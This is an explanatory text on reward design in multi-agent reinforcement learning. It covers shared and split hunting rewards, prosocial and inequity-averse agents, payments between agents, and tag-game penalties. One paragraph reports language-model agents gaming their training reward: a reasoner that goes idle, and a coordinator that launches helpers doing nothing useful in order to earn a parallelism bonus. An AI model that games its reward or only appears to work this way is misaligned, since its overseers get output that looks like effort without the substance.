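Giving each hunter the full reward for a shared capture can produce too much cooperation. Suppose a hunter alone catches $u = 0.3$ prey on average and a pair hunting together catches $v = 0.5$. Two hunters then catch 0.6 prey in total if they pursue separate prey, but only 0.5 if they hunt together. With full rewards, each still does better by joining the other, because its expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If they split the reward equally, each gains from hunting together exactly when doing so increases the total catch.

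An equal split and a captor-only rule give each hunter the same average reward if both are equally likely to make the catch. But the captor-only rule gives each hunter an incentive to be the one that touches the prey. Under that rule, a hunter that blocks an escape route and makes a fifth of the catches would get only $v/5$ on average.

Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of rewarding captures in a hunt where predators can create more predators. The team starts with two predators and can grow to ten, and a capture requires two predators within range of the prey. Each capture either gives every living predator a reward of 5 or gives them a total of 5 to divide among themselves. When the reward is divided, adding a third predator reduces what the first two receive unless captures rise by at least half.

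When the bonus was divided, learners that each maximised their own return tended not to add predators, even where a larger team would have earned more in total. VDN, which learns from the team's combined return, settled on about six. When each predator received the full bonus, ten predators were best for everyone, but independent Q-learning and PPO did not reach ten, while VDN did so easily. The penalty for adding a predator was 10 with the divided bonus and 50 with the full bonus, so the bonus rule alone may not explain the different results.

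#### Two hunters at once

When a reward requires two simultaneous attacks, hunting alone earns nothing. The Farama Foundation's *Tiger Deer* page describes this rule in MAgent2's Tiger-Deer game, which has 20 tigers and 101 deer. A tiger receives a reward of 1 for attacking a deer in the same step as another tiger. Attacking alone carries no penalty, which avoids the problem of hunters learning never to attack. Deer lose 0.1 when attacked and 1 when they die.

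Tigers are rewarded for each joint attack, not for the kill. A deer starts with 5 health points, loses 1 per attack and regains 0.1 per turn, so two tigers kill it with three joint attacks and earn a reward of 3 each. A tiger that attacks alone earns nothing and uses up some of the deer's health that the tigers could have been rewarded for removing together.

Tigers must eat to survive, though the reward function has no term for hunger. A tiger starts with 10 health points, loses 0.1 per turn and regains 8 by eating a deer. If it never eats, it dies after about 100 of the 500 steps. Tigers receive no penalty for dying, so a tiger that starves loses only the rewards it could have earned later. The Farama Foundation gives no training results, so it is unclear how readily tigers learn to hunt.

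Tiger-Deer has no equivalent of the hare. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a grid version of the Stag Hunt from Böhmer and colleagues, in which at least two adjacent hunters must strike a stag at the same moment, while one is enough for a hare. The game also penalizes the team for a failed attempt on a stag.

Coop Mining lets agents cooperate without acting in the same step. According to *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games, an agent gets 1 for mining iron alone, and two to four agents that mine the same gold ore within three steps get 8 each. Suppose two agents stand at the ore and one strikes it. If its partner strikes at random one step in five, the chance that the partner strikes in the same step is 20 per cent, and the chance that it strikes within three steps is 49 per cent. By the break-even formula, going for gold gives a higher expected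 reward than mining iron if the partner joins more than one time in eight.

That threshold is low, but iron reappears 2.5 times as fast as gold. A miner also usually cannot see its partner (*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 2026), so the hard part of earning the bonus is meeting at the ore.

### Level-Based Foraging

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduced Level-Based Foraging, the game with skill levels that Albrecht and colleagues use in their textbook. Later papers also cite a 2013 version. Up to four players next to an item can combine their levels to load it. The reward rule has changed since the game was introduced. In the original, each player that takes part in loading an item receives the item's full level as its reward, and −0.01 at all other times.

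The software that most later work uses splits the reward instead. Its documentation, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, gives the code. When a group loads an item of level $F$, an agent of level $\ell_i$ receives

$$r_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j} \cdot \frac{F}{F_{\text{total}}}$$

The sum runs over the agents that loaded the item, and $F_{\text{total}}$ is the combined level of all food in the episode, so the rewards for collecting everything add up to 1. (The introduction to the documentation speaks of points "divided by their contribution", but the code multiplies by the agent's level.)

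The table shows both rules for two agents of levels 1 and 2, without the division by $F_{\text{total}}$ or the small penalty for other steps.

| Item and who loads it | Original: level-1 agent, level-2 agent | Split: level-1 agent, level-2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, by the level-2 agent alone | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Level 2, by both | 2, 2 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| Level 3, by both | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |

The original rule contains a group bonus because the stronger agent gets 3 for loading a heavy item with help and 2 for the best item it can load alone. Under this rule, a helper never lowers the stronger agent's reward. Under the split, an unneeded helper takes a third of that reward, so the stronger agent has a reason to load the item before the other agent arrives.

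The split also limits what an agent can earn from one item to its own level, since the loaders' combined level is never below the item's. The level-2 agent gets 2 for loading a level-2 item alone and 2 for loading a level-3 item with help. Cooperation doesn't increase its reward per item and is useful only because the agent can't load some food alone. An agent that ignores items requiring help loses nothing until the items it can load alone run out or are too far away.

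Descriptions of the game do not always make clear which version of the rule applies, and returns from the two versions are not comparable. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) write in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* that agents receive a reward equal to the level of the collected item, which reads like the original rule. They also use a variant in which all agents must load every item together, which removes the choice between working alone and cooperating.

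### Dividing the work in a hunt

A reward rule can affect how agents hunt together as well as whether they do. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui et al. (2024) trained one, two or three predators to catch a single prey in an open square. The predators accelerated at 120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's rate. When there was more than one predator, either every predator received a reward of 1 for a capture or only the captor did, which made 15 conditions in all. Any agent that left the square received −1, and the prey also received −1 if it was caught. Each agent was an independent Q-learner, trained for a million episodes of up to 30 seconds.

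Predators at least as fast as the prey caught it almost every time, even alone, so they gained little from hunting in groups. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone and did much better in groups. The researchers compared these groups' success rates with those expected if the predators hunted independently. For example, if one predator succeeds 10 per cent of the time, two hunting independently should succeed 19 per cent of the time. Every group of slower predators clearly exceeded the rate expected from independent hunting, except the pair in which only the captor received the reward.

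When only the captor received the reward, both slow predators ran after the prey. When both received it, one chased while the other took a different route and blocked the prey's escape. The correlations between where each predator spent its time and where the prey did were 0.83 and 0.78 in pairs with captor-only reward, compared with 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker in pairs where both were rewarded. In one example, two predators started from the same positions under each rule. They caught the prey in three seconds when both would receive the reward, but failed to catch it within the 30 seconds when only the captor would.

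The paper uses "sharing" to mean that every predator receives the full reward, so a capture by two predators yields twice as much reward in total. This probably has little effect on the division of roles. Doubling or halving all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and here only the ratio of the capture reward to the penalty for leaving the square would change. A run that gave each of two predators half the reward would show whether this matters.

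With three predators, the success rate was about the same under both rules. The researchers suggest this was because space was limited, so even predators rewarded only for their own catches sometimes cut off the prey by using the edge of the square and the other predators' movements. Rewarding every predator for a catch therefore helped pairs, but adding a third predator made up for the lack of a shared reward.

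Ten men aged 22 to 25 then controlled the prey with a joystick, against predators that had trained only against a learned prey. Each man played 50 episodes in each of the five conditions with slow predators. Larger groups of predators again caught the prey more often and faster, so the hunting policies also worked against prey that behaved differently. A lone predator sometimes stopped in one place, which the groups rarely did. However, the human players were easier to catch than the trained prey, so the experiment tested the policies on unfamiliar prey more than on difficult prey.

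### Agents that value a partner's reward

Instead of raising the joint payoff, a designer can make an agent count part of its partner's reward as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such an agent prosocial. It maximises

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ its partner's. At $\alpha = 0$ it is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it weighs both equally. Pooling rewards across a whole group extends the same idea.

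In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ that hunts the stag alone gets 1.5, half of the 3 that its partner earns from the hare. It would get only 1 if both hunted hares, so it should hunt the stag whatever its partner does, and the same is true for any $\alpha$ above one third.

The researchers' own matrix was less favourable. Joint hunting gave each agent a reward of 2, foraging always gave 1, and hunting alone gave $g$, which they varied. With $g = -3$, a selfish agent should hunt only if its partner hunts at least 80 per cent of the time. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$, which weighs both agents' rewards equally, should hunt if its partner does so at least 40 per cent of the time. For these payoffs, equal weighting always halves the break-even probability, which therefore stays below one half however low $g$ is.

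In training, prosocial agents reached joint hunting more often than selfish ones, though not always. Making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, because the selfish partner then meets an agent that usually hunts, and hunting becomes the better choice for it too.

With five agents, the result depended on which agents played each other. On a star network, where four agents each play only with a central one, a prosocial centre greatly increased the chance that all would hunt. Once the centre hunts, each outer agent faces a partner that always joins. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence, since it was only one of each other agent's four partners.

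Coordination was even harder when the bonus depended on the member who made the least effort. In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives $A$ times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Even with a high $A$ and five prosocial players, they rarely coordinated on the best outcome. If the other four choose at random, a selfish player's first unit of effort raises its expected reward once $A$ exceeds about 2. The fifth unit increases the bonus only if all four others also choose 5, which has a probability of 1/1,296, so $A$ would have to be above 1,296.

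In the grid-world Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial made little difference. The agent the stag was chasing usually stepped on it alone, and even a prosocial agent then learned to keep away from the stag. Making both agents prosocial worked somewhat better, because each then had a reason to help a partner that would otherwise be gored.

A single prosocial agent did help in a plant-picking game, where a young plant gave a reward of 1 to the picker and a mature one gave 2 to both players. Agents playing at random often picked mature plants, and if one agent waited, the other easily learned to wait too.

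In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. A prosocial agent also learns from its partner's rewards, which add noise and can slow learning when the agent's actions hardly affect those rewards. If the partner is not adaptive enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by staying selfish.

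## Sharing reward across the group

A bonus for joint captures rewards agents only when they act together. A designer can go further and give each agent a share of the others' rewards. Helping a teammate then raises the helper's reward, even if the game gives no reward for helping.

### How much sharing makes cooperation pay

In the simplest scheme, each agent receives a mixture of its own reward $r_i$ and the group's average reward $\bar r$:

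$$\hat r_i = (1-t)\,r_i + t\,\bar r$$

Agents receive individual rewards when $t = 0$ and a team reward when $t = 1$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0. When the players choose differently, their average reward is 2, so the row player's mixed rewards are as follows.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
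|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | $2t$ |
| Defect | $4 - 2t$ | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if $3 > 4 - 2t$, and cooperating with a defector is better if $2t > 1$. Both conditions hold when $t$ exceeds one half, so cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. A bonus for mutual cooperation, by contrast, leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium.

The threshold rises with the size of the group. In a group of $N$ agents, the mixture gives an agent's own reward a weight of $1 - t + t/N$ and each other agent's reward a weight of only $t/N$. If an action costs the agent $c$ and brings the others $b$ in total, it pays when

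$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{N(1-t)}{t}$$

A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 and gives its partner 3. At that ratio of benefit to loss, helping increases the helper's reward after sharing only if $t$ exceeds 0.5 in a pair, 0.83 in a group of ten and 0.98 in a group of a hundred. The designer therefore has to share almost all of the reward in a large group.

### Lazy agents and credit assignment

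Sharing almost all reward makes learning harder because an agent's own actions barely change what it receives. If all 495 agents in Gather shared their rewards equally, eating a food item worth 5 would give the eater about 0.01, no more than the default penalty for one time step. Giving every agent the group's total instead of its average would restore the 5, but it would amplify the variation in the other 494 agents' rewards by the same factor. If rewards vary independently and by similar amounts across $N$ agents, an agent with a shared reward needs about $N$ times as many episodes to detect the effect of its own choice as one with an individual reward.

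The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which agent's action earned a shared reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) add in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that learners have trouble distinguishing their teammates' exploration from chance events in the environment. One result is the lazy agent, which learns to do little because its teammates earn the shared reward.

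An agent can become lazy because its teammate learned faster. Suppose a skilled forager collects ten items per episode. If a beginner also tries to forage, it collects one item but gets in the way, and the skilled forager collects only eight. The team reward is 9 if the beginner tries and 10 if it stands still, so the beginner learns to stand still. With practice, it might have collected eight items. An individual reward would have given it 1 for trying and 0 for standing still, so it would have kept practising.

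Idleness can be an agent's best policy when the group shares rewards but not penalties. Suppose the agents in Gather share the reward of 5 for each meal, but each still receives its own penalty of 0.1 for every attack it makes (leaving aside the extra 0.5 reward for hitting food). A meal takes five attacks, so the eater loses 0.5 and gains $5/N$. In a group of more than ten, gathering food therefore lowers the gatherer's reward, and each agent does best by staying idle. If the group shares the penalties too, a meal adds a small but positive $4.5/N$ to everyone's reward, so an idle agent has failed to learn.

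In foraging, an individual reward often does no harm, since every item that one robot brings home also adds to the team's total. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Tucker Balch trained teams of robots by Q-learning with three kinds of reward: one based on each robot's own performance, one shared by the whole team, and one that used reward shaping to guide each robot's actions. Teams with the individual or shaped reward foraged better than teams with the shared reward, and their members behaved more alike.

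Language models that learn together can also become lazy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, a system in which one model plays both a planner and a reasoner that carries out the plan. Both roles learn from the correctness of the final answer. After training, the reasoner often returned blanks or repeated the plan, and its messages had much less influence on the planner's next step. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of only three problems, but training should have raised it. The researchers trace the laziness partly to the learning algorithm, which averages over the turns of a conversation. If a four-turn and an eight-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much, and lazy conversations tend to be short. Removing the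 averaging reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. Rewarding delegation directly can cause the opposite problem. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a simple bonus for parallel work leads a coordinating model to launch helpers that do nothing useful. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore trains its Kimi model with a reward that combines a bonus for parallel work with terms for the quality of the result and for finishing.

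### Rewarding an agent's own contribution

A difference reward compares the group's score with the score it would have had without the agent:

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

Here $G$ is the group's score and $G_{-i}$ is the score without agent $i$. Suppose three foragers, A, B and C, can each pick up to five apples. A and B share a patch of six apples and pick three each. C picks all four apples in a second patch, and nobody visits a third patch, which has three apples. The table shows what happens if A moves to the third patch, so that B can pick five.

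| | A stays with B | A moves to the third patch |
|---|---|---|
| Apples A picks | 3 | 3 |
| Group score | 10 | 12 |
| Group score without A | 9 | 9 |
| A's difference reward | 1 | 3 |

A's individual reward gives it no reason to move. The team reward does, but if C picks two fewer apples, the team reward stays at 10 and hides the gain. The drop in C's harvest does not change A's difference reward, because it lowers the score with A and the score without A equally. Since A's choice has no effect on the score without A, any choice that raises A's difference reward raises the group's score by the same amount.

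This holds only if the score without A is what the others would have collected in A's absence. If a designer instead just subtracts A's apples from the group's total, the "score without A" is 7 if A stays and 9 if it moves. Subtracting that score from the total gives 3 both times, which is A's individual reward. In a simulator, the designer can run the episode again without A, but this is rarely possible with real robots.

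Some methods learn the comparison instead of rerunning episodes. COMA does so with the baseline described earlier, which averages over the agent's own actions. It subtracts this baseline from the estimated team return $Q$:

$$Q(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, Q\big(s, (b, a_{-i})\big)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $\pi_i(b)$ for the probability that the agent picks action $b$. Du and colleagues describe a related method, LIIR, which learns an additional reward for each agent and adjusts these rewards to raise the team's return. Both methods depend on learned estimates, which can be wrong while the agents are still changing their behaviour.

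### Raising the shared part during training

A designer can also keep the simple mixture and increase $t$ as the agents improve. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of five bots for the computer game Dota 2, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). OpenAI called the mixing weight "team spirit". It ran from 0 to 1 (The Register, *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018) and set how much each bot's reward depended on the team's average.

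OpenAI began with a low reward-sharing weight, at one stage 0.2, and raised it during training. At 0.2, an action that reduces a bot's own reward by 1 must give its four teammates more than 21 in total for the bot to benefit after sharing. At 0.9, the teammates need to gain only about 1.6. The bots at first took kills from one another and later learned to fight as a group.

According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the low value at the start made the learning signal less noisy while the bots learned basic skills. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since a beginner learns faster from a reward that reflects its own actions. However, agents that first learn to compete may form habits that a later change in the reward has to undo. OpenAI Five trained for ten months on 128,000 processor cores, so its success is weak evidence that a smaller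 project could rely on the same schedule.

### Cleanup, Harvest and the price of a fine

Much of the research on sharing uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in versions that Edward Hughes and colleagues described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Agents in both games get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and an agent has to leave the orchard to remove it with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and its benefit goes to whoever is picking apples. Each agent therefore does best when the others clean.

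Harvest is a version of the commons game described earlier, in which apples never grow back in a bare patch. Each agent gains from picking the last apples in a patch before another agent does. Published results for Harvest should be compared with care, because some versions let agents remove one another from play for 25 steps and others let them impose fines.

Imposing a fine reduces an agent's own reward by 1 and the fined agent's reward by 50, so a 2 per cent chance of being fined cancels the gain from taking one apple. A fine that stops an agent from overharvesting benefits everyone, but only the agent that imposes it loses reward by doing so. If all $N$ agents share the extra apples equally, that agent comes out ahead only if the fine leads to more than $N$ extra apples.

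Sharing rewards makes fines dearer still, because the agent that imposes one then bears part of the other's loss. Under the mixing formula, its own reward falls by

$$(1-t) + \frac{51\,t}{N}$$

For two agents with a full team reward, that is 25.5 instead of 1. Sharing rewards therefore conflicts with the aim of having agents police each other.

Fines also tend to disappear early in training. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup under several reward schemes. Under every scheme, the agents started with negative returns because they fined each other at random, and they soon stopped. At that stage, issuing a fine lowers an agent's own reward, and the agents have not yet learned any behaviour that a fine could improve.

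### Penalties for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues proposed a different change to the reward. They adapted inequity aversion, a model from behavioural economics, which penalizes an agent whenever its reward differs from the others':

$$\hat r_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others, and $\beta$ the penalty for having more. The formula compares smoothed rewards $e$ because agents rarely get their apples in the same step. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward shrinks by a fixed factor and then grows by its new reward.

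In Cleanup, inequity aversion penalizes a free rider as soon as it has collected more apples than the other agents, and for as long as its lead lasts. Without the penalty, not cleaning would reduce its reward only later, when fewer apples grew. Hughes and colleagues reported that inequity aversion improved cooperation in such games, where selfish acts bring quick rewards and the damage comes later.

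At best, inequity aversion turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If one player defects against a cooperator, the gap between them is 4, so the defector gets $4 - 4\beta$ and the cooperator gets $-4\alpha$. Cooperating becomes the better response to a cooperator once $\beta$ exceeds one quarter. But any positive $\alpha$ makes cooperating with a defector even worse than before, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium because it involves no inequality. If $\beta$ is one half and $\alpha$ is 0, cooperating is better when the partner cooperates more than half the time. If $\alpha$ is 5, the partner has to cooperate more than 95 per cent of the time.

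A large $\alpha$ can be useful in games where agents can fine each other. Suppose there are five agents, $\alpha$ is 5, and one agent's smoothed reward is 10 below that of a single rival and level with the rest. The agent loses 12.5 in every step until the gap fades. Fining the rival reduces the agent's own reward by 1 and removes the gap, so the agent has a strong incentive to do it. This can protect a common resource if the rival is ahead because it overharvests, but the agent has the same incentive if the rival is just better at finding apples.

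Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, lets the designer choose how rewards should be split. Kevin McKee and colleagues applied it to learning agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For each agent, they expressed the split as an angle and penalized the distance from a target:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\frac{\bar e_{-i}}{e_i} \qquad\qquad \hat r_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_i\big|$$

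Here $\bar e_{-i}$ is the others' average smoothed reward and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. A target of 45 degrees favours equal rewards, and a smaller target lets the agent keep more for itself. An agent with a smoothed reward of 10 when the others average 5 has an angle of about 27 degrees. McKee and colleagues found that agents trained in groups with a mixture of targets developed more widely successful policies than those trained in groups where every agent had the same target.

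The angle depends on the ratio of the rewards, not on their difference, which causes problems when rewards are negative. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that an agent that gains while the others lose can have the same angle as one that loses while the others gain. If the rewards are 10 and −10, the angle is −45 degrees whichever side gains, so the penalty is the same whether the agent exploits others or is exploited.

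Both methods also require each agent to know the others' rewards at every step. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but robots with different owners may not have access to each other's rewards.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Equality is a poor sign of cooperation if some agents earn more for the same behaviour. Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest with ten agents, five of which received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Agents could remove each other from play by zapping.

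With inequity aversion, the agents that earned less per apple stopped moving, and the others collected the apples. Under the formula, every apple a low earner picks narrows the gap, so standing still was probably not its best policy. More plausibly, the heavy penalties, which came whatever the agent did, obscured the small reward for an apple. Social value orientation produced higher returns and less zapping than inequity aversion, but the low earners aimed their zaps at the high earners. The reward itself encourages this, because removing a high earner brings the agents' rewards closer together.

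The researchers also tested an unequal version of Coins, a two-player game. In the original, an agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents that take every coin they can reach earn about 0 on average. In the unequal version, the coins were worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to the other, with the penalties scaled to match. Independent Q-learners took coins of both colours. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, though less from the agent with the higher rewards, and social value orientation helped only a little.

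Demir and colleagues then made three changes. They measured each agent's smoothed reward against its own highest and lowest values so far, so that agents compare how well each is doing by its own standard. They gave agents with more influence on the game a heavier fairness penalty. They also replaced the central record of rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they see one another. With these changes, the agents in Coins learned faster to take only coins of their own colour, and the low earners in Harvest no longer singled out the high earners.

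In a second version of Harvest, all apples were worth the same but half the agents had a wider zapping beam. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns and reduced conflict but widened the gap between the two groups. The modified method closed the gap.

The new measure has a weakness too. If others have exploited an agent from the start, its rewards have always been low, so even a slightly higher reward counts as a success. The designer also has to decide in advance which agents deserve the heavier penalty, which is not obvious in many games.

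### Combining altruism and fairness

Mixing rewards raises the group's total but takes no account of who does the work, while penalties for inequality do the reverse. Wei and colleagues combined the two aims in one formula for a pair of agents:

$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how selfish the agent is, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how strongly the formula favours equal returns. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so inequality plays no role, although the paper says this happens at $\rho = 0$. A separate term handles negative returns. The returns $R$ cover rewards still to come, whereas inequity aversion compares rewards agents have already received.

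The researchers used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ in Cleanup. If the pair has a return of 10 to divide, these settings give the outcomes the following values.

| Own return, partner's return | Weighted sum ($\rho = 1$) | With fairness ($\rho = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

Without the fairness term, an agent this altruistic does best to leave everything to its partner. With it, an equal split is best.

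In the harder version of the game, the cleaning beam failed half the time. The researchers trained each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward scheme | Runs in which both cleaned | Apples per episode, for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 | 120 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 180 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 140 |
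| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 310 |

The apple figures are the reported rewards per step multiplied by the 1,000 steps of an episode. In all ten runs where each agent received only its own reward, one agent cleaned and the other did not. Even a selfish agent has a reason to clean if its partner doesn't, because no apples grow unless one of them cleans.

Equal shares led to the same division of labour. The agents with equal shares used the cleaning beam almost as often in total as the pairs that combined altruism and fairness, but one agent did all the cleaning and got fewer apples for each use of the beam. A pair with equal shares has a team reward, so it would have gained from switching to the policies of the better pairs, but the learners failed to find them.

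In Cleanup, making the agents less selfish increased cleaning, but at the lowest values of $\alpha$, the rewards and the work became very unequal. Lowering $\rho$ spread the cleaning more evenly and left the total amount about the same.

In Harvest, most of the improvement came from altruism. The combined method collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for equal shares, 0.49 for agents with only their own rewards and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Rewards were already nearly equal under every method, so inequity aversion had little inequality to reduce. Agents with only their own rewards and agents with inequity aversion improved at first, then declined as they learned to strip the field of apples.

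These results cover pairs of agents, except for one set of Harvest runs with five agents. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues also found that their agents tended not to fine free riders, as one would expect from the arithmetic of shared fines.

### Payments between agents

Instead of fixing the shares in advance, a designer can let the agents pay one another. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a beam that handed out a reward of 1, split among the agents it reached. They also had the tagging beam of the original commons game. The researchers tried three ways of funding the gifts:

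- The giver paid for each gift out of its own reward.
- Each agent had a budget of 40 per episode that it could only give away.
- Each agent earned 1 to give away for every two apples it collected.

Agents with a budget of either kind overharvested and went through the same collapse as agents without gifts, from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents whose gifts came out of their own reward largely avoided the collapse and reached their final level about 2,000 episodes sooner.

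Generosity explains only part of this. Early in training, agents often gave gifts at random, and each gift lowered the giver's reward by 1 if another agent was in range. An agent could avoid this loss by removing the agents in front of it. Lupu and Precup conclude that these agents learned to aim the tagging beam early and could then limit the number of harvesters before the field was bare. In a test with both beams switched off, all the agents eventually overharvested, although those that had lost reward by giving became greedy more slowly.

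By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving. An agent does best by accepting gifts and making none, and these agents could not tell each other apart, so they had no way to reward only those who gave in return.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent called LASE shares its reward with a partner according to how much the partner's action helped it. LASE estimates how much higher its own return is after that action than it would be on average over the partner's other options. The larger the difference, the more of its reward it gives the partner. A partner whose action did harm gets nothing, which limits exploitation.

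In one round of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, if LASE predicted cooperation with probability $p$ and its partner does cooperate, LASE gives away a share $1-p$ of its reward. When both players follow this rule, cooperating with a cooperator brings 3 and defecting brings $4p$. Against a defector, cooperating brings $4(1-p)$ and defecting brings 1. Cooperation is better only when $p$ is below three quarters, because LASE gives nothing to a partner whose cooperation it predicted with certainty. Kong and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. LASE always cooperated in the Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it settled on cooperating more than half the time, but not always.

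Payments of a fixed size may also become too small if the game's rewards grow. In MATE, agents exchange tokens worth a fixed reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest token that secures cooperation. For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, it is 1. If every payoff is ten times as large, the dilemma is the same but the token has to be worth 10.

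DRIVE bases transfers between agents on the gap between their rewards. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour makes the opposite adjustment. If a defector keeps getting a reward of 4 while its cooperating neighbour gets 0, the neighbour replies with −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. This swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number does not change this.

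The researchers tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training, making it rise steadily, decay towards zero, rise in steps, or follow a wave that repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero. Agents using DRIVE kept the same level of cooperation under the first three changes and recovered quickly from dips under the wave. Agents using MATE cooperated much less in almost every case, sometimes less than agents that exchanged no rewards.

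Inequity aversion also did badly in these tests, but for a different reason. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\beta$ must exceed one third to remove the temptation to defect, whatever the scale of the rewards. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 5, so inequity aversion would be expected to fail even with constant rewards.

DRIVE depends on honest replies, because an agent that reports a false difference can penalise a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. If no agent takes part, the agents learn from their individual rewards, as they would without DRIVE. DRIVE handles large groups better than simple sharing does, because a defector's penalty depends only on its worst-off neighbour and does not shrink as the group grows.

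The method has the same difficulty with unequal agents as inequity aversion. If an agent gets 1.5 for an apple while a neighbour's average is 0.5, the neighbour's reply takes away 1, even if the agent has harmed nobody. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes agents of the same kind.

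## Opposed rewards for predators and prey

Unlike agents that share rewards, predators and prey have conflicting aims, because the predator receives a reward for contact and the prey receives a penalty. When both sides learn, each has to keep adapting to the other. Although the rewards depend only on contact, prey have learned to move in flocks, and predators have learned to break up the flocks or close in from two sides.

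### The tag game and its boundary penalty

A standard game of this kind is *Simple Tag* from PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent games. By default, three chasers pursue one runner around two obstacles for 25 steps. The runner has a top speed of 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the chasers. It loses 10 points for each collision with a chaser. In the code, each collision also gives every chaser 10 points, so the three chasers gain 30 in total and the game is not zero-sum. A chaser therefore gains by driving the runner towards a teammate, as in the hunts where every predator receives the full reward.

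The arena has no walls. A faster runner could escape for good by moving in a straight line, and the chasers would learn little from following it. The designers therefore penalize the runner for leaving. If $x$ is its distance from the centre along one axis, it loses the following amount in every step:

$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 0.9 \\ 10\,(x - 0.9) & \text{if } 0.9 \le x < 1 \\ \min\left(e^{2x-2},\, 10\right) & \text{if } x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

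The penalty on each axis is 0.5 at a distance of 0.95, 1 at the edge and 2.7 at 1.5. It reaches its maximum of 10, the same as the penalty for a hit, at about 2.15. The penalties for the two axes are added together, so prey beyond that distance on both axes loses 20 per step.

The runner can still benefit from leaving the arena briefly. At $x = 1.2$ it loses about 1.5 per step, so avoiding a hit that would otherwise be certain makes up for six steps outside. The chasers receive no penalty for leaving the arena and can follow.

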